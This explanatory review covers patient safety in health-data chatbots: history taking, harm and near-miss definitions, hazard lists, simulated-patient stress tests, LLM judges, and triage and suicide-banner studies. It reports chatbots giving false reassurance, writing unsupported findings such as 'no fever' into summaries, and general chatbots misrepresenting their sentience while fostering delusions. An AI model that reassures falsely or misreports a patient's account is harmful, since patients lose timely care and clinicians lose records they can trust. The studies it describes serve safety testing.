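# Patient safety in chatbots that collect health data: detecting harm, escalating to clinicians and reviewing conversations

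## How chatbots collect health data from patients

A health-data chatbot asks patients about their health in ordinary language and records the answers for care or research. It runs on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, which learns from very large amounts of text to produce its own. Hospitals, clinics and companies use these chatbots for work that once required a nurse's phone call or a paper form. Patients type or speak into a phone, and most of the safety problems arise because there is usually no clinician present. A patient can mention something dangerous when nobody is there to notice, and the chatbot's reply can make matters worse.

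### The main uses

The most familiar use is taking a patient's history before an appointment. Doctors' notes regularly leave out part of what patients report, which *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* attributes to time pressure, selective note-taking and differences in communication style. A chatbot can take the history while the patient waits. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 participants at two hospitals in western China. A third of the participants did not use PreA. The others spent about three and a half minutes with it, and it then wrote a report of their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read just before the consultation. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used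 PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), the diagnostic chatbot AMIE also interviewed patients before primary-care visits, under supervision.

A Google chatbot helps people work out what to ask their doctor and rewrites a summary after every turn of the conversation. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested it with 667 American adults through the Google Health app and gave another 135 a simpler chatbot built on the same LLM for comparison.

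After a patient goes home, hospital staff follow up by asking about pain, recovery and daily life, usually from a form. Some patients report their symptoms or mood more often, every day or every week. Clinicians call such a report a patient-reported outcome, the patient's own account of symptoms, function or mood without a clinician's interpretation. LLMs are still new to this work, at least in cancer care. In *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, Jeong, Cha and Suh (2026) searched four years of literature and found eight such chatbots, one of which collected patient-reported outcomes.

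People also use LLMs to track their own health. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) covers 45 LLM systems for tracking mood and emotion, of which 13 support journal-writing and nine are conversational chatbots. Other people use a general-purpose chatbot. In the diary study *More than Decision Support* (2026), 18 of 25 patients wrote that an LLM had helped them describe symptoms, keep track of health indicators or prepare for a visit. One LLM prompted a patient to inspect secretions with a cotton swab every day. Clinics don't see patients' answers to these chatbots unless the patients pass them on.

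Researchers collect personal accounts in much the same way. In *Micro-narratives*, Skeggs, Mehta and colleagues (2025) built an LLM tool that helps young people describe difficult experiences in a short story. For safety, they asked only for hypothetical stories in their first two pilots.

### Known answers and free text

An electronic questionnaire fixes both the questions and the possible answers in advance. The PHQ-9, a standard nine-item depression questionnaire, ends with an item on thoughts of death or self-harm, and the patient picks one of four frequencies. A clinic can therefore write a safety rule before the first patient logs in, such as alerting someone if the answer to item nine is above a chosen level, and test it on every possible answer. It is hard to choose that level and predict how many alerts will follow, but the clinic knows exactly which answer the patient chose.

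When a chatbot uses a form, patients can report only what the form asks about. *Multilingual Framework for Risk Assessment and Symptom Tracking (MRAST)* (Šafran, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists complaints about such forms: patients tire of them, remember badly, misread the questions, and sometimes find that the questions omit what troubles them most. Repeatedly answering the same questions about illness can also make patients anxious.

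An LLM chooses its next question based on the conversation so far and accepts any answer. A patient asked about their week may mention a rash and two missed doses in the same sentence. Developers cannot list every possible answer beforehand, so they cannot test a rule on all of them. The software has to interpret what the patient writes and can misinterpret it.

A chatbot system can also combine free speech with scripted questions. In the system that Šafran and colleagues tried with 166 cancer survivors, patients record a video diary in their own words. Software turns the speech into text and picks out symptoms, and a scripted chatbot then asks closed questions about them. The team avoided an LLM because a scripted chatbot cannot improvise a harmful reply, though the script also limits what it can say. Picking out symptoms from free speech is still the hard step, and if the software misses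 one, the chatbot asks no follow-up questions about it.

### From typed message to clinical record

Ana, an invented patient, is 58 and had chemotherapy nine days ago. Her hospital's chatbot messages her every evening. Chemotherapy can leave the body with too few white blood cells to fight an infection, so fever at this point is a danger sign, meaning a symptom or statement that calls for prompt clinical attention. Ana types that she is tired, was shivery last night, took some paracetamol and feels fine now.

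An oncology nurse would ask Ana for her temperature. The chatbot might instead ask only about her sleep, because she mentioned tiredness first, and her fever would never come up. In *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, Sorin and Klang (2026) distinguish this failure from a summary that omits a concern the patient stated, because the two need different fixes. They suggest that a chatbot ask what else is wrong before it asks about any one symptom in detail.

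The chatbot's reply can also create a new danger. If it tells Ana that it is good she feels better and that she should rest, she may go to bed instead of phoning the ward, as she had half meant to.

Ana may also stop answering before the interview ends. Participants completed the full sequence in only 500 of the 866 conversations that Tan and colleagues analysed. If the system informed the clinic only at the end of the interview, staff would not be told about Ana's shivering. For this reason, Sorin and Klang want potentially urgent answers to reach staff while the interview is still running.

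The database stores the transcript, the full text of one conversation between patient and chatbot. Few clinicians have time to read it, so an LLM condenses it into a summary. The summary can omit Ana's shivering, or report it as "no fever" although nobody asked about fever and Ana never denied it. The false report is worse than the omission because a busy reader can mistake it for Ana's answer. In a study that Sorin and Klang cite, GPT-4 left clinically relevant information out of 47% of its summaries of emergency department notes. Doctors wrote those notes, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often summaries of patient chats have the same problem. Letting Ana check the summary would catch some errors, though perhaps not one about the shivering, since she does not know that it matters.

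Finally, someone reads the summary and it becomes part of Ana's clinical record. In the trial by Tao and colleagues, specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, which is enough time to take in a summary but hardly enough to question it. Even a perfect summary comes too late if Ana's next appointment is twelve days away and nobody reads it before then.

### From electronic forms to language models

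Clinics first moved their paper questionnaires onto web pages and phones, which made them faster to complete, improved the data and lowered costs. The chatbots that came next followed scripts, which made them dull to use for long. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Power Chatbots for Collecting User Self-Reported Data*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether an LLM could collect health data from only a written instruction. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a role, such as "sleep expert", and a list of four or five items to find out. Forty-eight volunteers then talked to it about sleep, food, work and exercise, once to report a good day and once to report a bad one.

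The chatbots obtained 79% of the items. They covered the first item on the list in about 90% of conversations but missed the last item on the sleep and work lists in around 40%. Data were also less complete for bad days than for good days, probably because bad news drew more follow-up questions, and conversations with more follow-up questions covered fewer of the listed items. This is a problem for health services, which most need answers from the patients with bad news. An instruction to show empathy also lowered completeness, from 83% to 72%, in one of the two prompt formats.

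GPT-3 also made stranger mistakes. In six cases it wrote the user's next answer itself. When one participant said they had skipped their workout, the chatbot praised skipping as cardiovascular exercise. The volunteers were free to invent their answers and GPT-3 is now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots, but the kinds of error are still worth knowing.

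Later in 2023, *MindfulDiary* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to psychiatric patients with a journaling app that ran on GPT-4. To keep the conversation on track, the team split it into stages (small talk, exploration of the day, wrapping up) and gave the model a short instruction for each. A second GPT-4 component chose the next stage after every message. Another stage handled self-harm and suicide. The app turned each conversation into a diary entry, which the patient could edit, and sent it to a dashboard for the psychiatrist.

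Twenty-eight outpatients with major depression, aged 12 to 28, used a chatbot for four weeks and wrote 501 entries. About 6% of all messages were in the stage of the conversation that deals with self-harm and suicide. On the morning of a visit, their five psychiatrists spent five to ten minutes per patient reviewing the data. They looked at the trend in PHQ-9 scores, then at the summaries, and read the dialogue where they saw a sharp rise or drop. They liked what they learned, but said that summaries lose the patient's tone and pace, which psychiatrists use to judge a patient's mental state.

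### Chatbots in 2025 and 2026

Hospital forms are much longer than Wei's lists. In *Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 32 forms from real medical projects, which had between 10 and 146 questions each. More than half of the forms branch, so the next question depends on the patient's answer.

One study compared two designs for a chatbot that collects health data through forms. In the end-to-end design, the LLM receives the whole form and runs the interview alone. In the modular design, ordinary code stores the form, chooses the next question and returns to unanswered ones, while the LLM mainly groups related questions, words them and extracts the answers. All three models in the end-to-end test (Qwen-plus, DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4.1) handled a ten-question pain form well. On a branching form with 53 questions, Qwen-plus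 ended the dialogue early 20 times and skipped or missed questions 13 times. GPT-4.1 made each of those errors five times and altered the wording or structure of questions 18 times. One end-to-end session ran to 3,133 turns. The modular version, also using Qwen-plus, kept its accuracy steady across the forms and needed 47% fewer turns on average.

These errors are a good reason to leave the checklist to ordinary code, even if newer models make fewer of them. The study is weaker evidence about safety, because Qwen-plus played all the patients (one concise, one long-winded and one vague) and the team measured whether the form was complete and correct. A modular chatbot would have asked Ana for her temperature if the form contained that question. But its extraction step looks for answers to the items on the form, so it could miss a danger that the form does not mention.

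The studies with real people have a different weakness, because they excluded some higher-risk patients. Tao and colleagues excluded patients with psychological disorders. Tan and colleagues excluded people with known mental health disorders, sexually transmitted infections or pregnancy, and MindfulDiary's psychiatrists excluded anyone with specific intentions of self-harm. These precautions are sensible in a trial, but they mean that the published results come from lower-risk patients than an open service would see.

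### Judging a detector, and the four safeguards

A system that looks for danger in conversations can miss a dangerous conversation or flag a harmless one. A flag means that a human may need to look at the conversation. Suppose a program reads 200 transcripts from a clinic, of which 10 contain a real danger and 190 are harmless. If it flags 8 of the 10 dangerous transcripts, its sensitivity is 80%. If it leaves 171 of the 190 harmless ones unflagged, its specificity is 90%. Both figures are needed to judge a program, because one that flagged everything would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

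Calculating both figures requires knowing the correct answer for all 200 transcripts, including the unflagged ones. Tan and colleagues used an LLM to find conversations about the conditions they had excluded, and clinicians then checked each flagged case. This removes false alarms but doesn't show how many conversations the LLM missed.

An LLM judge is an LLM that scores transcripts against written criteria. *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (2026) describes one that uses four models. The first plays a patient and the second plays a doctor taking a history. The third extracts the separate facts about the present illness from their dialogue, and the fourth compares those facts with diagnostic guidelines. An LLM judge like this can read far more transcripts than any clinician, but it also makes errors, so a clinic has to measure its sensitivity and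 specificity as it would for any other detector.

Four safeguards are meant to prevent missed dangers to patients like Ana. Detection means noticing the danger. Escalation means informing a responsible human, who is expected to act. Supervision means a clinician watches the conversation live or approves the chatbot's words before the patient sees them. Review means reading transcripts after the conversation ends.

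Kim and colleagues used all four in MindfulDiary. Before each session, the app asked about suicidal thoughts and recent attempts, and a worrying answer blocked the normal conversation and alerted the psychiatrists at once. The self-harm stage also notified them instantly so that they could step in. In a pilot with five hospital patients, clinicians approved each message or wrote a better one. In the main study, the research team watched each patient's conversations live for the first week. After that, they reviewed conversations within 12 hours and passed any that contained words from a list of sensitive terms to the team's psychiatrists. One patient clearly expected the psychiatrist to read the conversations, and asked, "Have you seen what I wrote?" Another repeatedly mentioned suicide and self-harm, so an expert contacted that patient and the team suspended the app for three days. The patient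 resumed using it after a new assessment at the clinic.

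## What counts as harm, and how systems are tested for it

A clinic has to decide which events to count before it can tell whether its chatbot is safe. A clinic that counts only injured patients will learn about a fault after someone has been hurt, but counting every odd reply would take up staff time with things that never endangered anyone.

### Harm, hazard and near miss

*Medical devices* (2019), ISO's international standard on risk management for device makers, defines harm as physical injury to people or a worsening of their health, and it also counts damaged property and damage to the environment. It defines a hazard as anything that might cause such harm. For a chatbot that collects health data, harm means injury, delayed care or distress that a patient actually suffers, and a hazard is a situation or system behaviour that could lead to it. When the chatbot tells Ana, who is shivery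 nine days after chemotherapy, to rest, its reply is a hazard. If she then goes to bed with an infection that a nurse would have caught that evening, the delay in care is a harm.

Delay can count as a harm even though the chatbot didn't cause Ana's infection. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, quoted in PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), counted only injuries due to medical care "rather than the underlying disease", but its reviewers included a man with rectal bleeding whose physician had reassured him after a limited examination. Twenty-two months later he had colon cancer that had spread to his liver. The physician hadn't caused the cancer, but the reviewers blamed poor care for how far it had advanced. A chatbot that reassures Ana delays her treatment in the same way, over a shorter time. Distress fits the usual definitions of harm less well. One that PSNet cites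 covers only physical injury, so it would exclude a patient who spent a weekend frightened by something a chatbot wrote.

A near miss is a hazard that could have harmed a patient but did not, through luck or because someone caught it in time. PSNet gives the example of a nurse who hands pills to the wrong man in a shared room, and the man notices that they aren't his. *Adaption of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents* follows the World Health Organization (WHO) in using the term more narrowly, for events that never reach the patient. An event that reaches the patient without hurting them is a "no harm incident". Suppose Ana's daughter reads the chatbot's reply, fetches a thermometer and phones the ward. This is a near miss under PSNet's definition but not under the WHO's, so two clinics could report different totals for identical events. The wider meaning suits chatbots better, since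 a reply usually reaches the patient before staff could stop it.

*Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* makes a different criticism of the WHO scheme, which is that it doesn't separate near misses from incidents that carried no risk. Its own scheme gives near misses a separate category because staff can learn from them how to prevent future injuries. Sorting events this way still takes judgement, and PSNet warns that even highly trained reviewers usually reach only moderate agreement on whether an adverse event (an injury from medical care) took place.

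### Where the danger comes from

Some patients disclose a danger that existed before the conversation started, though not always when asked. *MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulated follow-up call after cataract surgery in which the patient mentions flashing lights and floaters only after the chatbot sums up that there have been no problems. The patient also admits to having been nervous about mentioning them. These symptoms can be signs of a detaching retina, which needs treatment quickly. A chatbot that ignored the patient's reply to its summary would miss them.

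The chatbot can also create a danger, through wrong advice, false reassurance or needless alarm. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, had 15 physicians assess 888 answers from four public chatbots. The physicians called an answer unsafe if acting on it could harm the patient, such as advice to drink salty broth when the patient might be a week-old baby. Between 5% and 13% of answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The models date from late 2024, so these rates are out of date, but the physicians' categories are still useful. One category is missing history-taking, as when a woman asks about "period bleeding" and the chatbot gives an answer that suits someone young, without asking whether she has been through menopause. Every sentence of that answer may be correct, but it is dangerous for a woman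 past menopause, because bleeding can then be a sign of cancer.

Draelos and colleagues also pass on a report that ChatGPT falsely reassured an elderly man who was having a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood flow to the brain that often precedes a stroke, and that this delayed his care. This is an anecdote, and they note that such cases may go unreported because few people search a patient's chat history after a catastrophe.

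The third source of danger is a bad record, like the invented "no fever" that Ana's summary might contain. A chatbot might ask a man with heart failure about his breathing and his ankles but not about chest pain, then write "no chest pain" in the summary. The nurse who sorts the summaries would put him in the routine pile, and he couldn't object because he would never see the summary. In psychiatric intake, the summary may include an inference about the patient's mood that nothing in the conversation supports.

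The best evidence on bad records comes from AI scribes, programs that draft a note from a doctor's consultation with a patient. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. In one consultation, the patient reported inflamed knees and the doctor found swelling and redness, but the note recorded that the patient denied both. In another, about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which might lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

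The 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the checkers were. LLMs did most of the checking, and in a sample, the share of notes with a failure ranged from 28% to 97% as the team changed the standard. The consultations were recordings or scripts, mostly with actors, and none came from live clinics. On the other hand, a clinician who reads a chatbot's summary has no memory of the conversation to check it against, unlike a doctor who signs a scribe's note after seeing the patient.

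Errors can also spread from one record to the next. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added synthetic AI-written notes to real hospital records. Summaries by other LLMs then included tentative diagnoses that the evidence didn't support, and the standard quality measures didn't detect them.

### Harm that builds up slowly

All of these dangers can arise in a single conversation. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) argue in *Alignment Plausibility* that developers concentrate on such acute harm, especially suicide and self-harm, because it is visible and exposes them to lawsuits. Over weeks or months, a chatbot may also make a user dependent on it, help them avoid what they fear, or reinforce a distorted belief by repeating it back to them. This harm can build up without any single message or conversation looking dangerous, in which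 case a filter that checks messages one at a time will miss it.

This could happen with a health-data chatbot. In an invented example, a man recovering from a heart attack reports his pulse every evening, and the chatbot tells him that it is normal. By the sixth week he is reporting it ten times a day and has stopped leaving the house. A reviewer could read any one of his transcripts and find nothing wrong.

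There is some evidence of slow harm from general-purpose chatbots. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 reports, about half of them from someone other than the user. Delusions featured in 55% and compulsive use in 13%. Only 64 reports included how long the person had used the chatbot, with a median of 12 months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chat logs of people who said that a chatbot had harmed them. In every case the chatbot had expressed romantic or strong platonic affinity and had misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Both samples come from people who reported harm, so they can't show how common it is, or how many of the users would have become ill anyway.

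*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test for this kind of harm. An LLM played 30 users, each with one of five psychiatric vulnerabilities and one of six aims, such as seeking agreement with a false belief. It talked to nine chatbots, and another LLM scored each reply for risk. Across 810 conversations, the scores rose as the conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. Risk was highest when ordinary supportive behaviour, such as validation, reinforced the user's vulnerability. Newer models generally did better than older ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had close to the minimum risk score.

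The simulated user was instructed to provoke failures, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users would encounter them. The conversations also lasted at most ten turns, far shorter than the weeks and months that worry Williams and colleagues. When 27 clinicians rated individual replies, their ratings correlated at only 0.41 with one another, slightly less than the 0.49 between clinician and LLM. If clinicians differ this much about a single reply, it is hard to say what the correct rating would be for six weeks of replies.

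Williams and colleagues make a good argument but don't measure what existing monitors miss. None of these studies examined a health-data chatbot. A short nightly interview about symptoms gives a delusion less chance to grow than open-ended companionship, but it reaches ill people every day. To notice harm that develops slowly, a clinic would have to compare a patient's conversations over time.

### How engineers list the hazards

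Most safety tests deal with single conversations, and MATRIX is one of the most thorough for chatbots that take patient histories. Lim and colleagues used a safety engineering method already applied to ships, cars and aircraft. They listed 17 types of input a patient might give during an interview, then wrote down what a safe chatbot should do in each case, which gave 28 expected behaviours. They then used a set of keywords to work out how each behaviour could fail. This produced 40 hazardous scenarios, which AI developers, a clinician and a safety practitioner refined in workshops.

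Four of the 17 input types show how the list works:

| What the patient does | What the chatbot should do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a danger sign that belongs to the condition under discussion | Acknowledge the emergency, explain the guidance, then go on with the questions | Gives false reassurance, or guesses at a diagnosis |
| Reports an emergency unrelated to that condition | Explain that it can't deal with emergencies and that the patient should seek urgent help | Ignores the emergency, or promises help that the clinical team can't give |
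| Corrects the summary to something more worrying | Change the summary and repeat it for confirmation | Overrides the correction |
| Leaves a question unanswered, or isn't sure | Make no assumption in the summary | Fills in an answer |

The method makes engineers consider ordinary moments, such as small talk or a half-finished sentence, as well as emergencies. But it can only find failures in behaviours that somebody thought to write down. All 17 input types fall within one conversation, so the list misses harm that builds up over several conversations, and none covers a patient who lies. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) describes the MATRIX list as self-contained and not tied to any outside risk management framework. Lim and colleagues say their approach aligns with the ISO standard, but that standard sets out a process for finding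 hazards, and following it doesn't guarantee a complete list.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes another way to build a list of risks. The researchers combined five existing classifications of medical error and had a panel of experts settle the definitions over several rounds. The final list has 21 risks in six domains, including patients deliberately making up information.

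### The simulated patient

To test a chatbot against the list, Lim and colleagues used an LLM called PatBot to simulate patients who do the awkward things on it. PatBot's written instruction describes the medical situation and the patient's temperament, for example moderately anxious and a little frustrated. It also includes one of the 17 input types, such as trying to make the chatbot help with the shopping. PatBot has to give short answers, say "um" occasionally and avoid medical jargon. It then talks with the chatbot until the interview is over.

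A human factors researcher checked whether several LLMs followed such instructions, then ranked the best of them for realism and placed Llama 3.3 70B first. Thirteen members of the public compared four of its conversations with four real clinician-patient conversations, without knowing which were which. In three of the four pairs, most participants thought the simulated conversation was more realistic.

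The participants disagreed about what realism is. Some thought a real patient would be brief and exact, while others thought real patients ramble. A conversation can also sound natural without being typical of a clinic's patients. An LLM may also make up details that its instructions leave out. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), the simulated patients were generally consistent, but one described past psychotherapy in one interview and denied it in two others because its profile didn't mention it. PatBot is good for checking how a chatbot handles a known difficulty, but it can't show how often real patients will present it.

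### Testing the judge against clinicians

Testing also requires deciding which conversations were hazardous. Lim and colleagues used an LLM judge, BehvJudge, for this. It receives a transcript, the expected behaviours and the hazards to look for, and returns a verdict with reasons. It is instructed to treat missing a hazard as worse than raising a false alarm.

The team tested the judge on dialogues with known answers. OpenAI's o1 model wrote 80 safe dialogues, one for each combination of ten medical specialties and eight input types. It then rewrote each dialogue twice to introduce a hazard, which made 160 hazardous dialogues and 240 in all. Ten British clinicians, each at least five years past graduation, labelled 24 dialogues apiece. The team tried six LLMs as the judge, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best.

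| | Clinicians | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Specificity | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The clinicians therefore missed about eight of the 160 hazardous dialogues, and the judge missed almost none. Both wrongly flagged about 13 of the 80 safe ones. *MATRIX* overstates this result by saying the judge outperformed clinicians. When the team compared verdicts on the same dialogues, counting both missed hazards and false alarms, chance could explain the judge's overall lead (p = 0.17). Only one clinician read each dialogue, so the study can't show how often two clinicians would agree.

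The test was also easier than detecting hazards in a real clinic. An LLM had inserted the hazards on request, and these may be more obvious than hazards that arise by accident. For each dialogue, the judge and the clinicians also saw a list of the hazards that might occur. In a real clinic, nobody knows beforehand what the patient will do, so a judge would have to look for every kind of hazard at once.

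This matters most for omissions, such as a question that the chatbot never asked. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges that compared clinical notes with their transcripts. Each judge was scored on how reliably it rated a flawed note below the correct version, where 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the note contained something added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Judges detected more omissions when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but even the better version caught only 37% of the notes with omissions. BehvJudge was given its checklist, which may partly explain why it did so well.

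Two thirds of the test dialogues were hazardous, a far higher share than any clinic would accept in practice. At that rate, about 93% of the judge's flags were correct. If only one conversation in 100 were hazardous and the judge were just as accurate, then in 10,000 conversations it would flag all 100 hazardous ones and about 1,580 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 17 would be correct.

Eight of the 12 *MATRIX* authors list an affiliation with Ufonia, a company that sells a chatbot of this kind and would benefit if regulators accepted cheap automated testing. However, the study doesn't promote a Ufonia product, and the team released its prompts and dialogues so that others can repeat the work.

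### The 2,100-dialogue benchmark

Lim and colleagues used the patient and the judge to test five LLMs as the chatbot. Each LLM went through 14 scenarios in each of ten specialties three times, for a total of 2,100 dialogues. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 69%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, GPT-4o 61%, Llama 3 70B 47% and Llama 3 8B 20%. The models did fairly well at declining inappropriate chat (72%) and at not assuming things the patient hadn't said (73%). They did worst in emergencies, passing 33% of dialogues when the emergency was unrelated to the condition under discussion and 18% when it was related. No model passed more than 30% of the dialogues with related emergencies.

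Some of these failures may come from the marking. The chatbots were instructed to send patients to the emergency services for emergencies unrelated to the condition, but the hazard list gives "asking them to call an ambulance" as an example of incorrect advice, so a chatbot could fail for following its instructions. For emergencies within the condition, the correct behaviour under the list is to explain the guidance and then continue with the questions. A chatbot that broke off the interview to get the patient to hospital might lose marks for a choice that many clinicians would prefer.

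The judge's false alarms also lowered the scores. If it wrongly failed 16% of safe dialogues, as it had in the earlier test, Gemini's real pass rate would be about 82%. The same correction raises the 18% only to about 21%, so false alarms at that rate can't explain the poor results in emergencies. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top-scoring model, was also the judge, so it was marking its own conversations.

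The models in this benchmark are now old. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a later test of patient-facing health chatbots, the strongest models passed on clinical safety in 97% to 99% of conversations. GPT-5.5, for instance, declined to give a beta-blocker to a patient with asthma. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the low scores in *MATRIX* shouldn't be taken as evidence about the best current models. Weaker models still do worse, with safety pass rates as low as 56% in the newer test. Open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, accounted for most of the safety failures.

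## Noticing danger during the conversation

Before anyone can act on a danger, the chatbot has to elicit the danger sign, usually by asking about it. The chatbot or another program then has to recognise the answer as dangerous. Next, the chatbot has to characterise the danger by asking how severe it is, when it began and, if the patient has mentioned suicide, whether they intend to act and have the means. A chatbot can do one of these steps well and fail at the next.

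### Asking, recognising and following up

If the chatbot asks Ana only about her sleep and her fever never comes up, it fails at the first step. This failure is the hardest to find afterwards because the transcript looks normal. It doesn't mention the fever, so no program can flag it.

On another evening the chatbot does ask about fever. Ana writes that she has no thermometer, but her teeth were chattering last night and she had to change her nightdress twice. Her answer would alarm an oncology nurse, but the chatbot checks only for a number, so it records her temperature as unknown and moves on to nausea.

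Daniel, also invented, has depression and answers questions about his mood every week. When the chatbot asks about thoughts of death, he writes that his family would cope better without him. The chatbot replies that this sounds very painful, flags the message and then asks about his appetite. A nurse who sees the flag doesn't know whether Daniel has felt this way for years or since yesterday, or whether he has been saving up tablets, so she has to phone him before she can tell how urgent it is.

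Losses at the three steps compound. A chatbot that elicits 90% of dangers, recognises 90% of those and characterises 90% of the ones it recognises gets a usable account of only 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A clinic needs to know which step loses the most, because each step needs a different fix. Adding a question about temperature to a form is easier than following up Daniel's answer, which requires the chatbot to leave the form for several messages and then return to it. If ordinary code picks the next question, the chatbot will go straight to asking Daniel about his appetite unless somebody has written a branch for his answer.

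### The Johns Hopkins pilot

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University scored these steps separately in a 2026 pilot of psychiatric intake, the first long interview with a new patient. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* describes the pilot, in which six clinicians each spent about 20 minutes typing questions to one of two simulated patients. OpenAI's GPT-4o interviewed each of the two patients five times, sending as many messages as the clinicians had on average. An LLM played the patients and was told not to say anything about self-harm unless the interviewer asked directly and carefully.

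| | Clinicians (6 sessions) | GPT-4o (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant items of history recovered | 38.9% | 88.0% |
| Unsupported inferences | 27.8% | 56.8% |
| Safety concern identified | 3 of 6 | 9 of 10 |
| Identified concern characterised | 2 of 3 | 3 of 9 |

GPT-4o collected far more of the history and asked about safety in all but one of the ten runs. In six runs, however, it changed the subject without acknowledging something the patient had disclosed. One patient admitted to sometimes getting tired of everything but denied any plan to act on it, and GPT-4o next asked about concentration. When a patient deflected in a similar way with a clinician, the clinician followed up for six messages in a row, moving from loss of pleasure to hopelessness and finally to means.

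The scoring overstates how well GPT-4o recognised danger during the interviews. GPT-4o filled in a form from the transcript after each interview, including a question about safety concerns. Its score of nine out of ten therefore shows that the danger was visible in the transcript, not that GPT-4o reacted to it as the interviewer. Across all the interviews, the clinicians both identified and characterised the concern in two of six, and GPT-4o did so in three of ten. These results are similar, but the failures were different. Half the clinicians never reached the concern, while GPT-4o usually reached it but moved on without characterising it.

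An unsupported inference in this pilot is a definite answer about a topic that the interview never covered. All of these answers recorded that the patient did not have something, like the "no fever" in Ana's summary. Nearly all were correct, because the team counted mostly things that many patients don't have. But guessing this way misses the patients who do have them, and those are the patients a clinic needs to find.

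The pilot was so small that if one more clinician had dropped the subject, the clinicians would have characterised one concern in three, the same share as GPT-4o. Both simulated patients had a safety concern, so the pilot can't show how often clinicians or the chatbot would raise a false alarm. The 20-minute limit probably explains part of the clinicians' low recovery of history, because intakes at Johns Hopkins routinely take more than an hour. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to newer chatbots, although Johns Hopkins staff can still use GPT-4o through the university's secure system for patient data. There is still good reason to score follow-up separately from recognition, because GPT-4o would have passed a test that checked only whether it found the concern.

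### Recognising an emergency

The best-known test of recognizing danger in 2026 concerned ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January to give health guidance to the public, including how soon to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) examined its triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The team wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone else had played the symptoms down or up. In each of the resulting 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already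 set the correct levels.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), advising an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. These responses covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one answer, ChatGPT Health identified the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but misjudged the urgency, arguing that the findings didn't prove respiratory failure. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, none of its 128 responses under-triaged the patient.

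It also over-triaged non-urgent cases in 83 of 128 responses (65%). Most of these recommended a scheduled visit when home care would have been enough, and none recommended going to the emergency department.

A friend's reassurance had a smaller effect than the headlines suggested. In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses when someone else had commented on the symptoms, and in 8 of 240 when nobody had. Ramaswamy and colleagues give an odds ratio of 11.7, from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT Health ‘could feasibly lead to unnecessary harm and death’, expert warns* (2026) misreported this as ChatGPT Health being nearly 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms. The comments included false alarms as well as false reassurance, only 21 of the 40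 shifts overall were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 shifts after a comment stayed within the acceptable range. The team found no significant effect in cases with one correct level.

The result on suicide is more worrying. One invented patient, aged 27, said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. When he described only his symptoms, ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 responses. When normal laboratory results were added, the banner appeared in none of 16. Of the 14 versions of seven suicidal scenarios, ten never produced the banner. Nobody outside OpenAI can say why adding laboratory results made a difference, but a blood count has no bearing on whether someone will take pills. Health-data chatbots often receive a frightening statement alongside normal results, so developers should test for this combination.

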